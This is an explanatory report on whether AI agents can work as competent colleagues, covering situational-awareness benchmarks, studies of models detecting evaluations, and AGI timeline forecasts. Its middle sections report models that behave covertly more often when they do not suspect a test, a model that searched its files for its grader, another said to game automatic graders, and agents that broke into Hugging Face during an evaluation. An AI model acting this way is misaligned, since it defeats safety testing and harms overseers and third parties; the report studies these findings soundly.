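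Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI work, made this gap part of his case that useful agents would take a long time. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that people should think of an agent as an employee or intern they might hire. Nobody would hire the agents of the day, he said, because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly, and didn't remember what people told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade.

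Karpathy had just written a small chatbot program called nanochat and had found agents of little help. He had written his own code to synchronize several processors, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard method. They had learned a great deal about how people usually write such programs but couldn't account for this one being different on purpose. A new colleague might make the same mistake, but Karpathy would expect to explain it only once.

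He also thought that people mistake a good demonstration for a nearly finished product. He had seen this happen with self-driving cars, where getting from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%. He said the team at Tesla got through two or three of these nines in his roughly five years there. The compounding-error table shows how much each nine matters, and Karpathy's experience suggests why adding one might take years.

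Patel had published his own argument that June in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out clips. Their first attempts were decent, but he couldn't coach them to improve as he could a human editor. In his view, people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and get a little better each time.

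He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students. The first one tries, plays badly and leaves. You write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next student, another beginner. However good the notes get, nobody learns to play this way, and Patel thought that improving a model by rewriting its instructions had much the same problem. A model sometimes picked up his preferences during a long writing session, but it lost them when the session ended.

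One reply is that much office knowledge is easier to write down than saxophone playing. Some models can take in about 750,000 words at once, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A company could give an agent its project records, old emails and meeting notes at the start of every job. The agent could also add its own notes, such as "the synchronisation code is non-standard on purpose". This would deal with Karpathy's problem in nanochat, provided the agent looks up the note and acts on it.

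Patel anticipated this and thought that summarising rich experience as text might work for programming, where nearly everything is already text, but would be brittle elsewhere. Many agreements between colleagues never get written down, and a record that a manager approved a discount may not show how reluctant she was. Developers could also train a model further on a company's own work, but Patel's editors had improved without anyone building a training exercise for each part of their job.

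A stronger reply doesn't depend on models learning the way people do. A model may start with enough general skill to need less on-the-job practice, and what one copy learns can in principle reach every other copy. Patel himself expected very rapid change if developers solved the problem, because copies working throughout the economy could pool what each had learned.

Karpathy quickly changed his view of coding agents, writing in February 2026 that they basically didn't work before December and basically have worked since. His remark shows that a forecast for agents in general may fit a particular occupation poorly. It doesn't settle how long other jobs will take, because he was talking about programming, where an agent can test its own work.

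### Agents doing real research work

AI companies can check these arguments against their own records, since their researchers use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

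The same post reports that over the previous six months, somebody had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The agents could still count as interns, because supervisors help human interns too. But the kind of help matters, and the count doesn't distinguish between supplying a fact that nobody had told the agent and correcting a judgement that a colleague would have got right.

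OpenAI also reports that its staff find agents excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, which counts against the strongest form of the on-the-job objection. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. An experienced colleague has local knowledge of how a company's systems break, and the agents evidently got enough of it from code, logs and documents to be useful.

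OpenAI published more detailed figures in November in its second *Research acceleration* post (2026). Agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains for seven months. But if the agents succeed about half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is somewhere around two or three hours, whereas METR's tests put their horizon at about a week.

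The rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same figures, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which developers train and test models. Agents did badly at some kinds of programming, so the difference between work with checkable answers and work that needs judgement can't fully explain the variation. The article also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved.

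Naam uses these figures to argue that the best-known charts exaggerate what agents can do at work. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, he calculates that at 80% success, agents handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. Repeating the earlier calculation from 16 minutes puts a month-long horizon a little over three years away with four-month doublings and nearly five and a half years away with seven-month doublings. Naam thinks even that would be too fast, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the charts between June and October.

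His comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. METR takes its task lengths from people who succeeded, while nobody knows how often OpenAI's researchers would have succeeded at the tasks they gave to agents. The researchers probably also knew the systems well, so work that would take them two hours might take a newcomer a whole day. Naam accepts that such differences could account for a factor of up to ten. That would still leave a gap of three or four times, probably in part because METR's tasks leave out the messiness of real work.

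Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, as Naam complains, but it let METR examine its internal records for eleven weeks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, summarises METR's finding that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

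Even if METR is right, agents can speed up research a lot without being able to do a researcher's job. An agent that watches training runs overnight gives people more hours to choose the next experiment. According to the Russian article, OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher who worked on the first stage of training still felt they could tell which ideas deserved attention better than the models could, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

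Some of METR's November tests depended on this kind of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving at designing evaluations too. A year earlier METR had rated them "clearly below the bar", and it rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

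The same limit appears when agents are compared with people on cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of effort for every 1% they cut from the training time, mostly on ideas that fail. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made none that survived checking. The best agent was better value than a person only up to a budget of about $3,300. METR has often seen agents do cheap, simple tasks faster than people and then fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow.

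The most direct test of the co-worker standard comes from an employer, Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's staff research and write about AI, so a firm with more routine work might have reached a different verdict.

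The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) finds that one of those two models, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an automatic grader will reward. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative too. If he is right, the model understands how graders will mark its work better than it understands what its user needs.

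## What tests show models know about their situation

One reviewer, Zvi, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra understands its graders better than its users. Since 2024, researchers have tested this kind of knowledge more systematically. Some quiz models on what they are and what they can do, and others check whether models can tell a test from real use.

### An exam about oneself

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine, Owain Evans and colleagues released in 2024, is a large exam made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, count seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions. Evans gave slightly different numbers in his 2024 interview, about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions. Among other things, a model has to:

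- answer factual questions about itself, such as when its developer released it;
- say what a language model can and can't directly influence;
- tell its own writing from a person's;
- judge whether a prompt comes from pretraining, fine-tuning or an evaluation;
- describe itself and its situation at length.

Evans's group gave the exam to 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, scored 54. Evans estimated that the highest realistic score was around 90, because the people who tried some of the tasks also made mistakes. On a few tasks, models did little better than guessing.

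Base models generally did much worse than post-trained models, as the incentive argument predicts. But the base version of GPT-4 beat chance on quite a few tasks, which surprised Evans. When his group asked it to describe itself, without mentioning AI, he expected it to answer as a person would, perhaps as a programmer called Bob in Chicago. It sometimes did, but 15 of its 20 answers discussed AI. Evans doubted that it knew what it was. He thought it more likely that the questions resembled ones people ask AIs, and that the model produced the sort of text that usually follows them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus, a post-trained model, inferred that it was "part of a research study testing AI self-awareness", which the prompt had not mentioned.

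A model can answer many of the factual questions from memory. Two of the other tasks are harder to pass that way. The first is Evans's task, which gives separate instructions for humans and AIs. The model has to notice that the instructions conflict, work out which group it belongs to, and follow the instructions for that group. If the researchers varied the order, a model that always obeyed the first instruction would be right only about half the time. Evans suggested making the task harder by adding instructions for systems with different abilities, so that a model would need to know much more about itself than that it is an AI.

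The second task concerns a model's own output probabilities. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program then draws one of them. In this task, the model must think of two random words and give one a probability of 70% and the other 30%. To succeed, it has to apply what it knows about language models to its own next word. Imitating earlier successes would not work. If a thousand models had each done the task correctly with their own pair of words, each record would show only one word and nearly all the words would differ, so an imitator would spread its probability over hundreds of words. Evans found that models tended to spread their probability too widely.

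In a simpler version, a model must write "0 1" fifty times and then something very unlikely. Evans connected both versions to deception. A model that had behaved well in a million tests and planned to behave badly afterwards would have to suppress a thoroughly trained habit because of what it knew about its situation. The tasks measure a harmless form of this self-control.

Scores on the full dataset are hard to find for models released in 2025 and 2026. The nearest substitute is AwarenessBench, by Li and colleagues, which reuses some of its tasks. They tested 18 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and gave a shorter version to 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. The best model scored 66.8 on that version, about the same as the engineers' average of 66.7, while the median model scored 57.9. The median model beat people at only one skill, judging which stage of development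 or use a prompt came from.

People did much better on self-awareness, where even the weakest group beat the median model by about half. However, Li and colleagues had dropped two of the four self-awareness tasks because they don't work for people. The remaining two tested recognising one's own writing and knowing whether one can answer a very hard exam question. Models may since have improved at something close to recognising their own writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that late-2026 models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it, though a model could do that without knowing which AI texts were its own.

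### Telling a test from real use

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use, the ability that matters most to safety testers. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

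Later papers give different figures for how well people did. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives about 0.92, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.819. The second figure may apply only to chats, because that paper used only the chat data.

Detection at this level can lead safety testers to underestimate how often a model misbehaves, but it can't easily hide the misbehaviour altogether. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, and misbehaves whenever it thinks nobody is testing it. It would misbehave in 20% of tests and 80% of real conversations.

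Needham and colleagues asked models directly, so their study doesn't show whether a model would think of the question by itself. Testers can check this in many newer models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk for FAR.AI, Hobbhahn said his team at Apollo Research first saw unprompted remarks about testing in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a figure of up to a third of runs for the same model in tests for scheming, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the test.

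Apollo Research then worked with OpenAI to compare an early and a late version of an experimental model from one long training run, which rewarded the model for getting better at tasks. The share of cases in which it reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The late version also regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show a similar rise during training, from 20% to 80%, though Hobbhahn thought this rise came mostly from training in good behaviour. In a separate small training run, Apollo Research and OpenAI first removed every example that mentioned evaluation, but the model still came to mention it more often.

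The remarks also affect behaviour. Hobbhahn and his colleagues deleted the passages in a model's reasoning where it had noticed a test, then let it continue. The model behaved covertly more often. When they added such passages to reasoning that had none, it behaved covertly less often. Neither change eliminated covert behaviour or produced it every time, and Hobbhahn did not know why.

The same models could be badly wrong about ordinary facts. Some had the date so wrong that they treated a scenario with the correct date as fake. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected any name but GPT-5 for its successor, and Hobbhahn's team had to rewrite a whole test to account for this.

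### What a model represents and what it remarks on

If a model remarks on a fifth of its tests, testers naturally wonder whether it recognised the others and kept quiet. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an answer in six open models, whose internal activity anyone can inspect. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer of the network, they calculated

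*v* = average of (activity after the "real user" prompt − activity after the "evaluator" prompt)

This gives a direction, *v*, in the network's internal activity. The further the activity after a new prompt lies along *v*, the more it resembles the activity after a "real user" prompt. At the best layer of each model, position along *v* separated real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

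They then had each model answer 1,000 questions from the honesty test three times each, and GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. Models were hardly more likely to remark on being tested when a question looked more like a test internally. The correlation between the two was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six, a randomly chosen direction correlated at least as strongly.

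Pushing the models' internal activity towards the "evaluator" side produced more remarks about being tested, raising the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The signal can therefore lead a model to mention a test, although it seldom does so unaided. Heidari and colleagues had versions from each stage of training for two models. In both, the base model already had the signal, which became clearer once the developers trained the model on example answers.

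These results make a model's silence hard to interpret, but an AUROC of 0.7 is far from perfect, so models must sometimes be silent because they don't know.

In EvalDetectBench, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues went back to asking models directly and corrected two problems with the earlier studies. First, Needham and colleagues had chosen questions to suit GPT-4.1, and those questions worked less well on other models. Li's team kept four of the earlier questions, added 16 new ones, and chose up to five of the 20 for each model. Examples include whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone, and whether the person asking already seems to know what a good reply would look like. A model's score for a transcript is the share of its chosen questions that the model answers with "evaluation".

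The second problem was that scores depended on which AI had written the replies in the real conversations. In a trial with six models, real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41, compared with 0.53 for those with GPT models and 0.60 for those with Gemini models. All of these scores should have been near zero. The models were partly reacting to each AI's writing style, so a study that mixed real conversations from different AIs could rank models in the wrong order.

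On 746 transcripts, the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did best in their family. If the models answer honestly, these scores are closer to an upper limit on what they would notice unprompted. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from what any company's users write.

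Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, report that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was aligned. The evaluator considered its results unreliable because the model said so often that it was being evaluated.

### Style, habit and use

Tests look different from ordinary requests, which is a problem for all of these studies. For example, people seldom ask a chatbot a question with four lettered answers. Devbunova separated the purpose of a prompt from its format by using four groups of prompts, including test prompts that read like conversation and real requests rewritten as exam questions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that two simple classifiers labelled as tests. The classifiers were trained on the internal activity of an eight-billion-parameter model.

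| How the classifier was trained | Tests in exam format | Conversational tests | Conversational real requests | Real requests in exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On exam questions and ordinary chats | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| On all four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The first classifier had learned only to detect exam format. The second did much better, which suggests that the model's activity contains some information about purpose as well. But it may have learned to recognise the datasets instead, since the conversational tests all came from one collection of dialogues and the real requests from another.

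Nayan and colleagues tried the same four groups on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, this time asking the models themselves. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had done well on Needham's chats dropped to about chance. They also reworded the Situational Awareness Dataset's questions about whether a model is under its developers' oversight. Even neutral paraphrases cut accuracy by about five points on average, with a significant drop in 13 of 36 models. Small models' scores on these tests therefore mean rather little. Larger models may depend less on format, but nobody has run the same controls on the best models of late 2026.

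How a model recognises a test matters more for the co-worker standard than for safety testing. If tests have a recognisable style, a model that notices only the style can still behave better during them, which is enough to concern a safety tester. But a competent colleague would also recognise a fire drill that didn't start with the usual email.

Models may also say "this may be a test" out of habit, much as students write "in conclusion". Heidari and colleagues found a weak link between internal signals and such remarks, which is consistent with this. Hobbhahn's editing experiments are evidence against it, but they are not conclusive, because a pasted remark may act as an instruction to be careful. Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a grader would assess their response cut their compliance with harmful requests by about five percentage points. Telling them the situation was real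 cut it by about six, so a model may become more careful whether it believes the situation is a test or real.

An Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described by Hobbhahn, provides better evidence. The researchers weakened internal features connected with fake or suspicious content, without changing the prompt. The model then remarked on tests less and misbehaved more. Those features may do other things too, but habit alone would not explain why the behaviour changed. At least some frontier models probably take a suspected test into account when they act.

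Recognising a test is also only one use of self-knowledge, and models may be worse at others. Uuk and colleagues reviewed six studies of situational awareness, three for and three against. The best-designed one, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), found that models failed practical tasks that required understanding the environment they were running in. Uuk and colleagues recommend relying more on models' behaviour than on their self-reports.

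Models can act on mistaken beliefs about their situation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and their reasoning about how they were being scored was partly wrong.

### Grading models against the five-part yardstick

The table below compares the best models of late 2026 with a competent colleague. The last column gives our confidence that a good direct test would confirm each grade. These percentages are judgements, because no such test exists for most rows.

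| Part | Grade | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What I am and what I can do | Meets the standard for basic facts, below it for predicting its own behaviour | The dataset's factual tasks; Blandfort and Pawar's study | 85% |
| 2. Who is asking and what they expect | Partly meets it | Useful work under supervision; complaints that models misread users | 60% |
| 3. What stage of work I am in, including tests | Roughly level with people when asked, less reliable unprompted | EvalDetectBench; Heidari and colleagues | 70% |
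| 4. The history and people of this workplace | Below it, except where good records exist | OpenAI's experience with troubleshooting; Patel's with editing | 75% |
| 5. How to act on all this in a new case | Below it | Epoch AI's trial on real work; how often OpenAI's staff had to intervene | 80% |

The first grade depends on which facts about itself a model needs for its work. Models know that they are AIs, and agents use their tools well. But Blandfort and Pawar found that models were poor at predicting their own behavior, and newer models were not detectably better. An employer would notice this if an agent promised to stand by a correct answer and then abandoned it under pressure.

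We are least confident about the second part because researchers have hardly tested it. AwarenessBench has a section on social awareness, but a typical question is where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks the turnip is. A model could get all of these questions right and still misjudge how much detail its user wants.

For the third part, the best score on EvalDetectBench is 0.89, which lies between the two figures for people on Needham's transcripts. The two sets of transcripts differ, so we can say only that models and people are in the same range. *The Reasoning Trap* is more cautious, saying that frontier models robustly recognize themselves as AIs but that their ability to tell testing from deployment is still emerging. It relies on studies from 2024, though, and models have improved since.

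The kind of mistake also matters. Mistaking a test for real work does no harm, but a model that mistakes a customer's database for part of a test may delete it. The second kind of mistake can be unacceptable even when it is rare, just as a pilot who mistook the aircraft for the simulator on one flight in a hundred would lose the job.

The fourth grade reflects the difficulty of learning unwritten office knowledge, and the fifth reflects how often agents still need help with work a colleague could handle. Epoch AI's trial is strong evidence for the fifth grade, but it covers only one employer, and a firm with more routine work might already be satisfied.

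A model has to meet all five parts to reach co-worker level. The chance that any of the best models has already done so is at most 20%, given 80% confidence that they fall short on the last part.

### Ngo's and Evans's predictions

Ngo's forecast of human-level situational awareness by the end of 2025 required only that networks understand what they are and how their actions connect with the world. Models from 2025 could say what they were, were better on average than people at judging which stage a prompt came from, and sometimes looked for the program that would grade them. However, Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence on models up to mid-2025 leaned against situational awareness, and some of those models were confused about the date.

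Ngo was probably right by his own definition, and we put the chance that a fair judge would agree at about 65%. His prediction would have failed by the co-worker standard, because models a year later still fall short on the last two parts. The bet ArtirKel offered would probably have ended in an argument about which standard to use.

Evans predicted in 2024 that models would reach the highest realistic score on the Situational Awareness Dataset in roughly three years, because the best score was rising by about ten points a year. At exactly ten points a year, going from 54 to 90 would take 3.6 years, until early 2028, and the best models of late 2026 should score in the high seventies. Without published scores for those models, we can't tell whether progress has kept to that rate.

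Models have clearly improved at telling tests from real use, one of the easier skills in the dataset to train by accident. When scores reach 90 will depend on the tasks where models were close to chance in 2024, and nothing published since shows how newer models do on them. Evans also warned that a high score might come from memorised answers or specialised training. Some of the questions have been public since 2024, so a score of 90 in 2027 would be more convincing if models did equally well on reworded questions.

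## How forecasts differ across researchers, surveys and AI companies

The best-known forecasts of 2025 and 2026 give dates for AI that could replace an AI company's programmers or researchers, and for artificial general intelligence. None of them mentions situational awareness. Any of these systems would need some of a co-worker's understanding of its situation, but how much depends on how the forecaster defines the system.

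### What the nearest forecasts are about

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places its first milestone, the *automated coder*, at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Such a system has to know what its tools can do, tell a scratch database from a live one, and find out why odd code exists before deleting it. These abilities belong to the first, third and fourth rows of the co-worker yardstick, but a model could have all of them and still misjudge an angry client.

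*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two later milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work.

An AI that does research would need the judgement in the fifth row, at least for research, because experiments go wrong in ways that no instructions cover. But it would work at an AI company, where code, logs and messages record much of what the staff know, and it might still fail to understand its situation in a family law firm. AI that outperformed experts at virtually everything would meet nearly all of the yardstick, so anyone who gives such AI a 35% chance by some year should give AI about the same chance or more of reaching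 co-worker level by then.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is mostly much stricter than co-worker level, since a competent colleague needn't be in the top tenth of any profession. But it's looser in one respect, because a system could count as AGI and still fail the tenth of an office job that depends on knowing who distrusts whom.

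The research project AI Impacts asks about *high-level machine intelligence*, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) explains as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. A survey by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), uses a much looser definition. It only requires AGI to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for.

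Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has questions about two versions of general AI. The "weakly general" version must pass a form of Turing test, a language-understanding test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The requirements for the stricter version include assembling a model car. A system could meet either set of requirements without being able to do an office job.

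### The latest dates

METR's November report on Anthropic changed several prominent forecasts. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Lifland's median date for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave his best-known forecast on 80,000 Hours in mid-2025. It is about AI that can do everything needed to run an AI company, including making the business decisions. In November 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, said that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

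AI companies announce targets as well as forecasts. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a shorter-range prediction about software at Davos in January 2026. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had given probabilities for an AI building its own successor.

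| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Mid-2025 | AI that can run an AI company | 25% within four years, 50% within eight |
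| Cotra | Late 2025 | AI better than the best experts at any remote computer task | Probably early 2030s |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish | Six to 12 months |
| Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without human involvement | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
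| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by its strict definition | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
| Metaculus question list | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus question list | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
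| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | Median 2098 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | October 2026 | AGI, by a loose definition | 22% say it exists, another 24% expect it within two years |

Two well-known sceptics give no year. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his essays about AI and computing power. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. That could be true even if a language model soon understood its own job quite well.

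### How the AI Futures Project calculates its dates

The group first relied mainly on METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project describes its original model as a forecast of the automated coder built on them, and the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a time horizon long enough for a model to count as an automated coder.
2. Estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) a model needs to reach that horizon.
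3. Project when a developer will have that much, allowing for AI that speeds up research in the meantime.

The length of task a model must be able to complete is largely a judgement. If the length models can manage doubles every four months, requiring a year of work instead of a month makes the forecast date about 14 months later.

The next input is how much faster people at AI companies work when they use AI. Forecasters can still use this measure after models have outgrown METR's tasks, but the figures often come from employees' own estimates. METR found that Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's latest internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that these answers came from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Faster coding also doesn't speed up model improvement by the same factor,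 since experiments need chips and time too.

Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on tests or polls. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), frontier AI company revenue starts at about $20 billion a year and grows 4.1-fold annually. The time until it reaches $100 trillion, not far short of the world's annual output, is then

log(100 trillion / 20 billion) / log(4.1) ≈ 6 years

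which gives the end of 2031. So far the trend has held. Nine months of such growth would bring $20 billion to $58 billion, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026. The AI Futures Project gives this method only some weight, because revenue trends often change and nobody knows how much revenue AGI would bring in.

Lifland and colleagues then got a direct estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research from METR's report. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7 times the old pace. Their existing model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only those in which AI had sped up progress that much by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved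 later.

Simpler methods gave somewhat later dates for the milestone. Extrapolating models' *research taste*, their judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it seems, because most of them rely on the same reports from one company. The February date also comes from a small, unusual group of simulations, since even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. The model had just been wrong about the present, and Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

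METR's estimate is also uncertain. If the overall acceleration were 1.3 times instead of 1.9, AI's part would be about 1.2 times. If the overall acceleration were 3 times, AI's part would be about 2.6 times. METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

### What it means to expect AGI in 2050 if it happens

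The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel two questions: how likely is it that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year would that happen if it does? The median expert answered 80% to the first and 2050 to the second. The second answer is a *conditional median*, which leaves out the futures in which AGI doesn't arrive this century. To get the overall chance by 2050, we multiply:

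0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%

The experts' conditional answers also included a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, or 20% and 60% overall. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057, seven years after the headline date.

This multiplication is only approximate, because the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 30%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give a 95%, 10% and 50% chance, in the same order, that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are about 29%, 8% and 48%, with a median of 29%.

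The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional, since they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This assumption matters because in September Amodei called for a slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and a 30% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance is then 45%, so the forecaster could truthfully call the event likely or unlikely, depending on whether they assume no slowdown.

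### Why the dates are so far apart

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Nearly half of Cybernews's 103 researchers thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a much stricter version of AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. One person can also have a short timeline for one milestone and a long one for another. A forecaster commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. On a closer look, they expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did and AI that beats top experts later, and said their views weren't very stable.

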